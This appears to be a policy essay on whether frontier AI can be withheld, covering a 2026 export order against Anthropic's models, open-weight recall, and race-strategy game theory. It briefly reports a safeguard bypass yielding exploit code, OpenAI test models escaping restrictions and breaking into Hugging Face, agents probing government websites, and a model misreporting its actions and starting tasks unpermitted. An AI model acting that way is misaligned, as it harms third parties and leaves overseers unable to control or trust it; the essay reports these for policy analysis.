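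Some dangerous uses need only a few copies of a model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 can run on 64 chips, the minimum Mozilla recommends, and a foreign data centre can rent more than ten times that many to Chinese companies without a licence. A group that wanted one capable model for a single cyber-attack or weapons project could get enough chips under any of the rules described here, so the only way to exclude the group would be to keep it from getting the model.

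## Withholding finished models

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers decides who may use it, and can change that decision at any time. In June 2026 the American government made that decision for Anthropic, and no customer could use the company's newest public model for almost three weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI also voluntarily withheld models or parts of them that year. These cases show how quickly a developer can stop others from using a model, and what is lost when it does. They are weaker evidence on whether a developer can stop others from replicating one, because rivals were already building their own models.

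### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse such as hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in important software.

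Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes this as an order to suspend foreign access, which it was in practice because Anthropic had no licences.

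Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, leaving its other models available. An ordinary account may show a payment card and a network address but not a passport, and one company's account can serve staff of many nationalities.

| Date | What changed | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
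| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce required licences for all foreign persons | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | A second letter exempted listed partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | No customers | Listed American organisations |
| 30 June | A third letter ended the licence requirement for both models | No customers until the next day | Listed American organisations |
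| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | The public, worldwide | Listed American organisations, with other partners to follow |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates for the return, and Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) confirms that worldwide access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The government kept some influence after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5.

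### What the government was trying to withhold

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

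Anthropic tested other models on the same material, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If those tests are right, the government withdrew Fable 5 over something people could already do with a model anyone can download.

The order could still have served a purpose. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. A broader bypass of those safeguards could therefore have exposed abilities that nobody else was selling. Anthropic said that nobody had found one by 30 June. It has an interest in playing down the danger, but it also reports that CAISI, the government's testing body, tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and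 judged both extraordinarily strong. If that report is accurate, Sacks's account looks exaggerated.

The models became available again after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) attributes the government's reversal to the availability of comparable capabilities elsewhere. The new safeguards explain the reversal at least as well, since officials could point to them as a result of the dispute.

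Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of its four criteria is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools already widely available. This criterion makes sense for a single incident, but if every developer applies it, each carelessly released model lowers the score of the next bypass, and the least careful developer gradually sets the standard for the rest.

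### Whether remote use is an export

Rozenshtein considers what an export control on AI could cover. The weights fit existing law best, but Anthropic's weights never leave its servers, so a control on them would mainly affect its foreign employees. Dangerous information in some answers might also qualify, because the export regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyber-attacks. Neither theory obviously justifies cutting off foreign customers who want help with ordinary tasks, such as making a spreadsheet.

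That required the government to treat any use of the running model as an export, which it had not generally done before. The Bureau of Industry and Security had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive neither the underlying technology nor the source code. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the bureau lacked authority over remote use.

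The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau impose a licence requirement on a company at once, without public consultation. The bureau had used such letters before to stop chip sales to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Commerce relied partly on a provision about military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied the requirement to foreigners anywhere in the world. It could cover foreigners inside the United States because American law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export" to their home country. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from that rule because of its effect on American business.

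A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Reddie (2026) considered the government's power over models served from the cloud still unsettled after the second letter, and the third letter removed the restriction without resolving the question. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none had to. The episode is good evidence that a government can restrict a company for a few weeks, but much weaker evidence that it could keep a model from foreigners for years.

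Some critics want the government to have this power, but by statute. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, complains that officials had no option between doing nothing and ordering a worldwide shutdown. He and a Republican colleague have introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require frontier developers to keep the technical means to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process based on technical facts.

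### Restriction by choice

Anthropic had already withheld a model voluntarily. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, because it considered the model too powerful to release without safeguards. It gave the model to institutions that would use it to find security flaws. Fortune (2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries eventually got access, including Japan and South Korea.

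Nationality posed no problem for Anthropic here because it chose each partner in advance and needed to identify only those organisations. Keeping a list of permitted users is much easier than screening the general public, but it works only while the list is short. The developer also gives up revenue from everyone else in return for some protection against distillation.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 was only partly voluntary. On 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI offered the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown reports that OpenAI did this at the government's request and called it a short-term step towards general release. After the order against Anthropic, a request from the Commerce Department was probably hard to refuse. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes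 an emerging system in which the government controls the release of frontier models.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted access to its full cyber functions. In September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" cyber capability on the company's risk scale. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions for more users through its Daybreak programme.

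Fable 5 and Mythos 5 follow the same pattern, with one underlying model behind two sets of safeguards. A developer gives up far less this way than by withholding the model entirely, since most customers never ask for an exploit. But millions of people can then send requests to the dangerous model and look for a way past the safeguards, whereas only chosen partners could use Mythos Preview.

### How soon rivals had similar models

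Mythos Preview's hacking ability was exclusive for a few weeks at most. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, and *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a forum post, cites a finding by AISI that the two models were essentially equal at hacking. Yet the post also describes Mythos and Fable 5 as the point when Anthropic pulled clearly ahead. Both can be true if Anthropic led in other skills, or if its lead began with the June models.

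OpenAI did not have time to build GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos Preview. It must have been training GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was still testing Mythos Preview, so nothing Anthropic withheld in April could have delayed GPT-5.5.

Developers of open-weight models took longer. AISI had measured their lag at four to seven months. If that lag held, they would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. In July, Kimi K3 was still far worse than the best closed models at building attacks. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore probably gave defenders some months before attackers could download a similar model, but only because OpenAI also didn't release GPT-5.5's weights.

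Astra's lead in hacking is harder to date because general customers never had its full cyber functions, and its rivals' strongest models were restricted too. When every leading developer holds back its best hacking model, outsiders can no longer tell from public releases who is ahead or by how much, and have to rely on bodies such as AISI, which get access before release.

### Customers look for substitutes

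The June order exposed customers to a new kind of risk. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies plan for a supplier's technical failure or bankruptcy, but Anthropic was operating normally and was legally barred from serving them. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their operations had to stop in the middle of tasks, usually with no right to compensation. Most could switch to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so they lost only what Fable 5 could do beyond those models.

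Governments reacted to the possibility of a longer cut-off. The first letter had made no exception for allies, and the French president publicly warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight (Peterson Institute, *Fable of the Mythos Saga*, cited in Woodward and Rogoyski). Fortune (2026) reported that customers, especially in Europe, now saw they needed fall-back options, and that more American companies were discussing open models.

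Lawfare reports that the Japanese developer Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged foreign customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. These sales pitches show that the companies expected such arguments to appeal to customers, but Sakana's claim of frontier capability needs independent testing.

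Chinese developers were the obvious beneficiaries, because they publish most of the best open-weight models. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* quotes Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, who called it "a gift to China" to ban Fable while selling China the chips to build its own version. It also reports that Microsoft and other companies were considering how to offer Chinese models. Low prices had already given them a reason to do so, so it is uncertain how much the order influenced them. Talk of fall-back options is also weaker evidence of switching than cancelled contracts would be, and the restriction lasted less than three weeks, which was too short to force many customers to switch.

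Finding a substitute for an American model does not necessarily help a country build its own. A European bank that moves to a Chinese open-weight model has protected itself from the US government without bringing Europe any closer to training a frontier model. Europe did replicate GPS with Galileo, but that took many years and public money. The order will likely have a small, indirect effect on who can build AGI, mainly through revenue. Customers who leave American developers stop paying for American research, and some will pay Chinese or domestic companies instead.

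Chinese models carry a similar risk for their users. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict its companies' future models, for example after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Beijing could not take back models that foreigners had already downloaded, but a government relying on them would fall further behind each month.

### Why published weights cannot be recalled

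Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* notes that American control is strongest while an American company hosts the model. Every request to Fable 5 passed through servers that Anthropic controlled, so the company could shut the model down on 12 June by refusing all requests, and make the repair on 1 July by putting a new classifier in front of every user at once. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

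A developer that publishes a model's weights has none of these controls. Anyone who downloads the files can run the complete model without contacting the developer, which has no account to close and often doesn't know who the user is. The developer can delete the files from its own site and ask other sites to do the same, but copies remain on private disks, and one copy is enough for the model to spread again. A court can order named people to delete their copies, but it cannot find everyone who has one, especially in countries that ignore its orders.

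Copies get harder to find over time because users alter them. Many users compress the weights to fit on fewer chips or train them further for a particular job. The altered file no longer matches the original, so a website that blocks only exact copies will miss it.

A developer can't fix copies of a model that others have already downloaded. If researchers discover that a published model is unexpectedly good at designing malware, its developer can release a safer version, but an attacker can keep using the old one. The classifiers that protect a hosted model are separate programs, which anyone running the weights can leave out, and further training can remove protections trained into the weights. A developer could instead distribute encrypted weights that run only on approved hardware and require a key it can revoke. This would preserve some control, but the model would no longer be open-weight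 in the usual sense.

Large models are somewhat easier to contain. Few people own the 64 chips that Kimi K3 needs, so most users rent them or buy access from a hosting company. A government could order the hosting companies in its territory to remove the model. This would stop many casual users but not a well-funded group with its own hardware. It would also work less well each year, because chips improve while the model stays the same size.

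A developer that wrongly withholds a model can publish it the next day, but one that wrongly publishes a model cannot take it back. How much wrongly publishing a model matters depends on what other developers would have done. If another developer would have published an equivalent model five months later, publication brings the danger forward by five months. If nobody else would have published one, the first developer's decision is responsible for all the harm.

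A developer can keep the choice open for longer by selling access first and publishing the weights later. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, but it promised the weights within 11 days. The British and American assessment came out a week after the release, so Moonshot had at most four days to change its decision in response to the findings.

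## What non-excludability implies for safe development

The value of one developer's caution depends on how long its rivals would take to catch up. Developers and governments that want AGI built safely have five broad strategies, which differ greatly in how much they require keeping AGI from other developers.

| Strategy | Exclusion it needs | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down alone | Rivals must need a long time to catch up | A less careful rival may take the lead |
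| Gain a lead and spend it on safety | A lead longer than the safety delay | Leads are short, and racing for one costs safety |
| Deny rivals the inputs | Control of something rivals can neither make nor do without | Requirements fall and controls leak |
| Bind everyone by a common rule | None among members, but some way to stop outsiders | Members must be able to check on each other |
| Share safety findings | None | Rivals may ignore them |

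### Slowing down alone

A developer that slows down removes some danger at once, because it stops training and running systems it considers unsafe. In Gan's model, a lab that almost stops its capability research lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, even though its rivals keep racing. Rivals that see the lab holding back may also feel less pressure to hurry.

However, a careful developer that quits may hand first place to a careless one. Suppose the leader's AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the runner-up's, seven weeks behind, would have a 20% chance. If the leader quits, AGI arrives seven weeks later and the risk doubles. A developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals therefore has a reason to stay in front.

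Every developer can believe that its own AGI would be safer than a rival's. Those most confident of this are the most likely to continue, including those that have underestimated the danger. The argument for continuing also works only if the developer will actually use its position to be careful; otherwise, it has just added another competitor to the race.

### Gaining a lead and spending it

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses a well-known version of this plan, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He wanted the United States to compete hard for a healthy lead so that it could later "cash in" part of that lead for extra time to work on safety.

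A developer stays ahead only if its safety delay is shorter than its lead. Suppose it is four months ahead and discovers a fault that will take a year to fix. If it stops for the year while its rival continues, the rival catches up after four months and is eight months ahead at the end. Working at half speed would make the lead last eight months, but the developer would still give up only four months of progress before the rival caught up. To delay for the other eight months without falling behind, it would need something beyond its lead, such as a rule that stops the rival too.

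Racing for the lead also leaves less time for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, assume for simplicity that racing doubles the speed of development. Each new model is then the most advanced for half as long, so researchers have half as long to learn from it before the next one arrives. Suppose a developer races for a year while its rival keeps to the normal pace. It does two years' work in one, so it gains a year's lead but loses a year of study. If it then waits for the rival to catch up, it only regains the year it lost.

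Giving up study time for a lead could still be worthwhile. Researchers may learn more about AGI from a system close to it than from weaker ones, and a capable system could do some of the safety research itself. But if the rival speeds up too, the developer loses the study time and gains no lead.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt two of Aschenbrenner's political assumptions. He seemed to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without attacking first, and that the US government would want to use its lead time for safety work. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to do this. A company could use its own lead time this way without waiting for the government, but the leading American companies are usually only weeks apart.

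### Denying rivals the inputs

Export controls on chips and strict security at AI companies can lengthen a lead without making the leader hurry. They also reduce the number of developers able to build AGI, and they don't require anyone to trust a rival's promise. In the example above, controls that delayed the rival by eight months would give the leader enough extra time for the rest of the safety delay.

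Existing controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by months, and any fixed control becomes less effective as training gets cheaper. A rival is also likely to see controls as an attempt to win the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat slowing competitors and not slowing itself as the two priorities of a racing country. A government could answer that it wants the extra months for safety, but this would be credible only if its own developers used them that way. If they continue at full speed, the controls have widened their lead without making AGI any safer.

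### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A government could also threaten to wreck a rival's project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would first use covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles against data centres. If every state expects this response, none has a reason to start a superintelligence project.

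The proposal's main attraction is that it needs neither a treaty nor trust between states. Its supporters think that threatening a rival's project would be far less of a burden on a state than racing, and that even a temporary halt would give safety researchers more time.

Saboteurs can easily target data centres but not algorithms. As methods and chips improve, developers will need smaller installations for the same work, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to slow progress without stopping it permanently. Better security could make deterrence more dangerous, because if projects become resistant to hackers and saboteurs, missiles are the only way left to attack them. A government that misjudged what a data centre was doing could then start a war between nuclear powers. Deterrence also fails if the rival's leaders don't believe the threat, for instance because they think superintelligence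 is far away.

Experts disagree on whether states would carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. Evidence of such improvement would come late, and it would come from inside the rival's data centres, where outsiders see least.

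Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still consider deterrence worth studying. They cannot say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race is more likely to lead to nuclear war, since both could.

### Binding everyone by a common rule

A rule that slows every developer equally leaves their order unchanged, so nobody has to give up a lead. Whether countries would keep to such a rule depends on what they gain by breaking it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for RAND, models this with two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace.

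The first country to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c* for the added danger. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of finishing first, while a country at the normal pace facing one that accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, which are illustrative numbers. The payoffs to one country are then:

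| Its own pace | Rival keeps the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 3.6 − *c* |
| Accelerated | 8.4 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating too always gains 2.4, because the country bears *c* either way. If the rival keeps the normal pace, accelerating gains 2.4 − *c*. In general the comparison is between *c* and

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

When *g* is greater than *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept the normal pace. When *c* is greater, the race is a coordination game. Each country keeps the normal pace if it expects the other to, and accelerates if it expects the other to accelerate.

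The payoffs also determine how much trust a country needs to hold back. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, its expected gain from accelerating is *g* − *qc*, so it should hold back only if *q* is greater than *g*/*c*. With *c* = 4, it has to be more than 60% confident that its rival will hold back. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification, or ways for each country to check what the other is doing.

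Copying makes cooperation easier in this model. Suppose the second country can copy enough of the first one's AGI to raise *B* from 2 to 7. Then *g* falls from 2.4 to 0.9, and the confidence required falls from 60% to about 23%. *A Prisoner's Dilemma* doesn't explore this case. It assumes that exactly one country develops AGI and leaves for later work the possibility that the follower has the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a related reason to expect a smaller prize. A country might dominate others only if its AI were many steps ahead, and a rival a few months behind might be too close to dominate.

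In a second version of the RAND model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. With probability *p* it does not arrive in a given round, and each country instead earns an interim return, *C* if both keep the normal pace and *F* if it alone accelerates. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, both will keep the normal pace when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*g* − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

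With *g* = 2.4 and *c* = 1, the normal pace must earn at least 0.16 more per round if the chance of AGI arriving is 10%, and 1.4 more if it is 50%. A rule is therefore easier to establish while AGI still seems distant. But a company that sells AI usually earns more by being ahead, which makes *C* − *F* negative. Then the rule will hold only if the countries fear the danger more than they value finishing first, or if they can punish cheating later.

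Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are optimistic about checking compliance because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and to have few links to the rest of the economy. That description fits a secret government programme better than the AI industry of 2026, in which the companies closest to AGI use the same kinds of data centres for research and for serving customers.

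### Sharing safety findings

Non-excludability helps with safety methods, because developers want their rivals to copy them. Rendall and colleagues argue that joint safety research between the United States and China could succeed even if agreements to limit AI fail, because the research would raise the chance that the first developer knows how to control what it has built.

The objection is that safety research alone cannot make a race safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Only one, a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with people's, is mainly a technical problem. The others are misuse by whoever controls AGI, a war to prevent a rival from getting it, a series of disruptions that society can't absorb, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines.

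A developer loses little by publishing findings that mainly help control AI, so it has little reason to withhold them. Sharing capability research is harder to justify. In Gan's model, publishing every capability finding immediately slows the race as much as a common rule would, but in practice it would also help any developer outside the group.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers may reach the same dangerous capability and each decide separately whether to use it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show why such a group is likely to use it too often, even if every developer cares only about the common good.

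In their model, *N* agents each estimate the value of an initiative and go ahead if the estimate is positive. The true value is *V*\*, and each estimate includes a random error with cumulative distribution *F*. If the initiative is in fact harmful, the chance that a given agent mistakes it for a good one is

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*),

and the chance that at least one agent does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

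If *V*\* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one agent makes it is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. The most optimistic agent's estimate determines the outcome for everyone, even though the average estimate may be quite accurate.

Suppose that each of ten AI developers independently has a 5% chance of going ahead recklessly. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. With three developers it is 14%. For ten developers to be as safe as three, each one's chance would have to fall from 5% to about 1.5%. Keeping others from replicating advanced AI therefore matters even if every developer is fairly responsible, because it limits how many could go ahead recklessly.

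These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. But developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they may all be wrong together. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the available evidence is misleading. If it is, each developer has a 50% chance of going ahead, and otherwise none does. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of ten goes ahead is only about 10%. With three developers it is about 9%, so excluding the other seven would reduce the risk only slightly, and better evidence would reduce it much more.

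Competition connects developers in a different way, because a developer that goes ahead may frighten others into following. This does not lower the chance that somebody goes first, but it increases the number of reckless projects afterwards. The 40% is also too high because it counts reckless developers that are years from being able to build AGI. *N* should include only developers that could build it in the period in question.

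Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this position become less willing to act alone. Each could ask what the initiative is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful. In one of their examples, an agent should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four. This requires good will but no communication. A company that would earn billions by going first has a reason to act even when it thinks the public would be worse off.

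*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history does not support the principle of conformity, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. An employee who reveals a danger against colleagues' wishes acts alone but may benefit everyone else. The case for conformity is stronger for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

The same mathematics applies to vetoes. If a treaty needs all ten developers to sign, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the treaty has a 40% chance of failing. Negotiators can reduce that risk by letting the treaty take effect without unanimous agreement, but they then need a way to deal with developers that don't sign.

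### "Someone else will build it anyway"

This argument combines the separate questions of whether anyone will ever build AGI, when, who will do it and how safely. Falling costs make it likely that many developers could eventually build AGI, if it is possible at all, but that leaves the other three questions open. If one leading company stopped, another might reach the same point only weeks later. If every American developer stopped, Chinese developers at their present lag would need about seven months to get there, and probably longer without American models to learn from. Those months could matter a great deal if safety researchers were close to solving a problem, and who builds AGI could matter more.

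Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the argument holds, given its assumptions. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it regards that result as equally bad whether or not China keeps control. Because 10% is lower than 20%, the United States builds. This conclusion depends on the 20% staying the same whatever the United States does. If American restraint, backed by inspections, would lower that figure to 5%, the United States should hold back.

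The RAND model similarly assumes that the danger is no greater with two countries accelerating than with one. If a second racer does add danger, a country should hold back even when its rival is certain to race, provided the added harm is greater than *g*. A second racer would add danger if, for example, each project had its own chance of going out of control. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility but do not model it.

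Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the belief in a race can help cause one. A country that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary for survival, and the rival's response then seems to prove the country right. They start from the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assume and revise them in light of the dangers and the doubtful prize:

| Outcome for one country | Racing view | Their revision |
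|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival does not | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| The rival races and it does not | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only of strict dominance. With the revised numbers, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival would still race. Their case therefore also depends on the claims that restraint makes the rival less likely to race and that cooperation brings benefits of its own. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

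Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the effect such a belief can have with the story of the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realised that a uranium chain reaction might produce an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

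Whether China is racing to AGI is similarly uncertain. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign in the Chinese government's public statements or actions that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they cite research that traces the race narrative mostly to American sources. They also note that Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. But Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American leaders, whatever their government intends. The evidence therefore supports the claim that someone else could build AGI soon much better than the claim that someone else will race no matter what we do.

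### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of more powerful models, takes into account whether it has a lead over competitors. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

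This follows the four-month example, since a developer without a lead can't pause without losing its place. But if three evenly matched companies all adopted the policy, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to pause, even if all three thought a pause necessary. The condition also requires Anthropic to judge its lead while rivals may be hiding their best models.

Companies did pause that year, mostly after failures of their own. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI had halted training of its most advanced models for two weeks, and linked the decision to risks in its forthcoming Astra model. According to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, the pause covered only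 reinforcement learning for models intended for release, and OpenAI was prepared to slow down again if it could not guarantee enough control. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on 3 September.

A wider pause followed later that month. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI stopped training its latest models after its agents had probed American government websites, and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It then cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the model misreported its own actions more often than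 its predecessor and sometimes began tasks without permission.

Although OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, InfoCity reports that the training pause did not affect the model and that OpenAI planned to use it as a base for further reinforcement learning and new GPT-6 models. OpenAI kept most of what it had gained by building the model, so cancelling the release was a smaller sacrifice than giving up the model would have been. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of how far OpenAI had slowed down.

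Competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. The companies must have done most of the training for both models before OpenAI's second pause, so the releases don't show that anyone sped up to take advantage of it. In August, Anthropic reported that it had also paused some riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after security failures of its own. These pauses suggest that companies will accept short delays without a formal agreement, at least after an embarrassing incident, but they were too short to show whether a company would give up the lead.

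Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed more lasting measures in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, the news agency ANI reported: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators do not slow anybody down, but they could provide the verification that a later agreement would need. Companies would find it harder to coordinate the pace on their own, partly because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products could break competition law.

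The American government showed little interest in a speed limit. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump from that month: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 29 September, he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Auditors might help the companies trust one another, but the accord sets no common pace for them to check, and no Chinese developer signed it.

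### The costs of successful exclusion

If a developer or government managed to keep AGI to itself, it would have time to be careful, and fewer people could use the technology recklessly. But it would also have enormous power over everyone else, including its own citizens. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would give the few people who control it a similar advantage at home, making a coup far more likely. A democracy that won the race to protect itself from authoritarian rivals might therefore stop being a democracy.

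Elections, courts and a free press could restrain the people in control, but each depends on outsiders knowing what those people are doing, and secrecy aimed at rivals would keep these outsiders uninformed too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that laws and institutions take time to adapt, and that people can't debate a system whose existence is secret. A government could give access to cleared inspectors and a legislative committee, as it does with intelligence agencies, though the public would then have to rely on their judgement.

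Effective exclusion may also give rivals a stronger motive for war. In Katzke and Futerman's account of an American superintelligence project, China can keep pace by stealing the results if espionage works, but if it fails, China may decide that an attack is its only way to avoid permanent defeat. Heavy security could make an attack easier by concentrating the work in a few places. The United States could avoid the danger if China was unaware of the project's importance, but that would remove much of the reason to race. It could also avoid the danger by hiding its progress, which is unlikely for such a large project, or if China thought it had a good chance of winning, which would mean a close race with little time for safety.

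The danger of war is greatest if a lead in AI is likely to bring lasting domination. Rendall and colleagues point out that political leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to fight over it, and that attacking a nuclear power is an extreme step. A frontrunner that wants to exclude others for the sake of safety could further reduce rivals' motive to attack by letting inspectors see its most advanced work, promising rivals a share of the benefits, and offering to stop if they do. Each of these measures gives up some of the exclusion, and rivals will believe the promises only if breaking them would hurt the frontrunner.
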